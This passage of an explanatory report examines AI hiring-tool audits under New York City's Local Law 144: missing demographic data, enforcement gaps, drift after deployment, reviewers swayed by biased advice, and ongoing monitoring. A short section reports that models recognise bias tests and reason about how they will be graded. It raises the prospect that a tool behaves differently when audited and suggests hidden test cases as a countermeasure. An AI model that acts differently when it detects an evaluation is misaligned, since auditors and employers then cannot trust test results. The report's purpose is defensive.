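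Missing data make the ratios still less certain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits for each group's selection rate on the assumption that everyone with missing details belonged to that group:

selected ÷ (applied + unknown) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + unknown) ÷ (applied + unknown)

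Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50 of 100 White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, and the race of another 60 applicants is unknown. If all 60 were Black and the tool had rejected them, the Black selection rate would be 45 ÷ 160, or 28%, and the ratio would be 0.56. If the tool had instead selected all 60, the ratio would be 1.31.

On this assumption, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is deliberately extreme, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. When they instead assumed that the people with missing details had the same mix of backgrounds as everyone else, the share fell to 28%. That is still high enough that a ratio of 0.85 offers only weak reassurance when many people's details are missing.

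The law requires a new audit every year, so comparing reports across years should have shown whether results last. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report in only 13 cases. Some employers had replaced the old report with the new one at the same web address, and the reports didn't identify the tool's version. If a ratio changed, readers couldn't tell whether the tool or the applicants had changed, or whether the auditor had selected different data.

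### What auditors said about getting data

*Auditing Work* (2024) helps explain why the reports are so uneven. Its researchers interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. The law places duties on employers, but the vendor usually holds the data, so auditors had to persuade a company with no obligation to help them. One interviewee said getting vendors to cooperate was among the biggest obstacles to compliance and described having to be "aggressive" to get the data. Confidentiality agreements between vendors and their customers also got in the way.

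*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules let auditors decide how to get access, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One interviewee said that a dishonest auditor could easily pick records that would give "stellar results". Galdon Clavell and González Sendino note that the law doesn't say which period or place the data must come from, and they suspect that some published audits used data on applicants from outside New York.

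Some clients didn't record applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. Others relied on guesses. Auditors described inferring race and sex from names, which the rules forbid, and one client assumed half its applicants were women because half the population is.

Interviews are good evidence that these things happen and of how they happen, but not of how often. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports declined. People who sell audits may also blame vendors for problems they partly caused themselves. Still, the accounts give an employer reason to start collecting the data it needs long before the audit, and to get the vendor's agreement to supply the rest before signing the contract.

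Even a cooperative client can decide what the auditor sees. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe an approach in which the client tests the system and the auditor checks the evidence the client submits. Most of them worked for BABL AI, one of the three firms that produced the most reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. They argue that auditors judge tests more impartially when they haven't run them. That may be true, but the approach offers little protection against a client that submits misleading evidence. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suggest that regulators fully re-examine a small random share of audited systems, which would give clients a reason to be honest without costing much.

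### Enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law. The review concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which was responsible for enforcement, relied mainly on complaints. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone line, and most never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Low numbers of complaints are therefore not evidence that employers were complying. Applicants would also struggle to complain about a tool they didn't know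 the employer was using.

The department had checked 32 companies and found hardly any violations. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and identified 17 potential violations, including problems with the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors and the data they used. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison does not cover employers that published none, where violations may well be more common.

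The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement. They write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

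A published audit can satisfy Local Law 144 and still be almost useless to an employer deciding whether to trust a tool. An employer that gets an audit from a vendor should ask how many of the applicants in it were the employer's own, which jobs they applied for, and how many had missing details.

### What changes after the audit

Even a sound audit result can stop being true when the tool or its setup changes. The vendor may update the model without telling users, as explained earlier. An administrator may add a line to the prompt or connect a new set of documents without knowing that the audit depended on the old settings.

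Results can also change when the tool stays the same. Stanford HAI cites a report that companies now receive nearly three times as many applications for entry-level jobs as in 2022. An employer that still interviews the same number of people has to raise its pass mark, which can magnify the effect of a small difference in scores.

Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, with group B's average a fifth of a standard deviation lower. If half of group A passes, 42% of group B does, and the ratio of their pass rates is 0.84. If applications triple and the employer raises the pass mark so that only a sixth of group A passes, about 12% of group B will, and the ratio falls to 0.73. The tool would then fail the four-fifths rule, which it passed before applications rose, even though nobody had changed the prompt. An auditor can anticipate this by reporting the ratio at several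 pass marks.

Staff may also use a tool for tasks that nobody audited. An employer might test an email assistant on summaries and draft replies, but a manager might then ask it which of three internal candidates sounds most committed. *BiasLab* (2026) notes that people in HR increasingly use general-purpose models to summarise candidates, draft screening criteria and rank applicants. It also found that the models it tested consistently favoured AI-assisted hiring, which makes them a poor source of advice on whether to buy a hiring tool.

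There is much less evidence on how often staff use audited tools in unplanned ways than on bias in hiring software. An employer can find out by sorting a sample of logged requests by task, after telling staff that it does this and removing personal details where possible. If a tenth of the requests involve a task the audit didn't cover, the employer can test that task or block it.

### Reviewers who follow biased advice

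Employers often answer worries about bias by promising that a person will make the final decision. This helps only if the person notices when the tool is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this in the 528-person hiring experiment mentioned earlier. Participants screened résumés with simulated AI systems that favoured candidates of a particular race.

Without AI advice, participants chose candidates from the different groups at equal rates. With advice from a biased system, they chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. The recommendations could sway their decisions even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant. An employer therefore can't assume that staff who distrust a tool won't be influenced by it.

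The 90% is the highest figure, not the average, and the researchers simulated the AI systems so that they could control how biased the systems were. An experiment also can't show how often recruiters overrule a tool during ordinary work, where they may know the job better but have less time. These are good reasons not to apply the percentage to a real workplace. But the results still cast doubt on the assumption that human review will correct a biased tool, because the participants could have corrected it and often didn't.

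Human review may not happen for applicants the tool rejects. Pymetrics positions attracted about 2,400 applications on average, and Bommasani and colleagues believe that employers were unlikely to look at those the software didn't recommend. If so, a reviewer could correct the tool's mistake when it wrongly recommended an applicant, but not when it wrongly rejected one.

An auditor can test how people review the tool's recommendations as well as the tool itself. For example, the auditor can give two groups of reviewers the same past applications, one group with the tool's recommendations and the other without, and compare their choices. The auditor can also include deliberately wrong recommendations in a training exercise and count how many the reviewers catch. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Aylin Caliskan, one of the researchers,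 supports educating users but doesn't want to place all the responsibility on them. That seems right, since it is usually easier to repair or replace one tool than to get hundreds of reviewers to resist its influence.

### Models that recognise a test

A pre-deployment result might also not hold once the tool is in use if the model behaved differently because it recognised the audit. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models identified most of the obvious bias tests as tests when asked afterwards, though that doesn't prove that recognising the tests changed their answers.

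Developers now report in their own evaluations on whether models can recognise that they are being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which includes cases where a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded. In a correction six days after publication, OpenAI added that finding no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in all settings, and that readers should consider this result together with the evidence that the model can recognise evaluations. Written reasoning is also incomplete evidence, because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it.

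OpenAI was concerned with alignment rather than CV sorting, and nobody has shown that a workplace tool shows less bias when it detects an audit. Still, precautions take little effort. Besides using the disguised comparisons and ordinary accounts recommended earlier, auditors can mix a few test cases into normal work after roll-out. If the tool does clearly worse on live work than on audit cases of similar difficulty, it may have detected the audit, but an unrepresentative test is usually the more likely explanation.

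### What monitoring adds

Monitoring means checking a tool repeatedly while people use it. Unlike a pre-deployment audit, it covers the real applicants, the current settings and staff's actual decisions.

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines a non-generative recruitment system in use at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency. The study covers about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies between September 2017 and September 2022. The agency's analysts chose search terms, searched for candidates on a platform called TalentClue and drew up shortlists for employers.

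Overall, men and women had almost the same outcomes. But for jobs with mid-range salaries, the ratio of women's shortlisting rate to men's was 0.786, and it was 0.77 for women aged 46 to 55. The first figure is too close to 0.8 to read much into which side it falls on. The data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, so differences in qualifications may explain part of the gaps. Gender was also missing from 24% of the records.

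The gap also changed over time. Men's shortlisting rate was 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022, so an audit in either year would have been misleading about the other. The 2017 figure covers only the last four months of the year, and it isn't clear from the records whether the platform, the analysts or the labour market narrowed the gap.

People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force but didn't appear in the records. An impact ratio can't detect this, because a group with no candidates has no selection rate. Galdón-Clavell found the gap by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics, a check that any employer with a large applicant pool could repeat.

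Other questions could not be answered because nobody had kept the records. The agency didn't document which search terms analysts chose or whom the platform had filtered out, and TalentClue didn't disclose how its matching worked. Monitoring depends on records, so an employer has to decide which ones to keep before the tool goes live. For a generative tool, they should include the prompt, the version, the documents retrieved, the output and what the employee did with it.

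Galdón-Clavell concludes that organisations should monitor fairness continuously. Galdón-Clavell founded Eticas, which sells such monitoring, and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion, but the changes over time support it.

An employer can check whether audit results still hold by regularly rerunning a fixed set of test cases from the original audit and having experts grade a random sample of live outputs. If the results on the fixed cases get worse, the tool has probably changed. If they stay the same while live results get worse, the cause is more likely new kinds of input or new uses.

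Small samples can easily miss a change in the error rate. Suppose the audit found errors in 12 of 200 outputs, or 6%, and the true rate has since doubled to 12%. A new sample of 200 has only slightly better than an even chance of showing a statistically significant increase. An employer that grades 50 outputs a month would need four months to grade 200, so staff should also have an easy way to report serious errors immediately.

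Frequent checks also produce false alarms. If an employer runs a separate test every month at the 5% significance level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. It makes sense to take a larger sample after a single bad month, and to withdraw the tool immediately only when the errors are serious.

When a tool screens job applicants, live records show how well the people hired perform, but not how well the rejected applicants would have performed. The tool could turn away excellent candidates for years without the records revealing it. To check for this, recruiters can review a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the tool's decision. They can also interview a few rejected applicants, which costs more but gives better evidence.

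Monitoring can't replace the first audit, because it finds a fault only after the tool has affected someone, and it needs the audit's results as a baseline. Some employers may also prefer not to monitor because, as *Null Compliance* points out, measuring disparities creates evidence that applicants or regulators could use against them. An employer can make monitoring harder to avoid by deciding before roll-out who receives the results, which results will pause the tool, and who has the authority to pause it.
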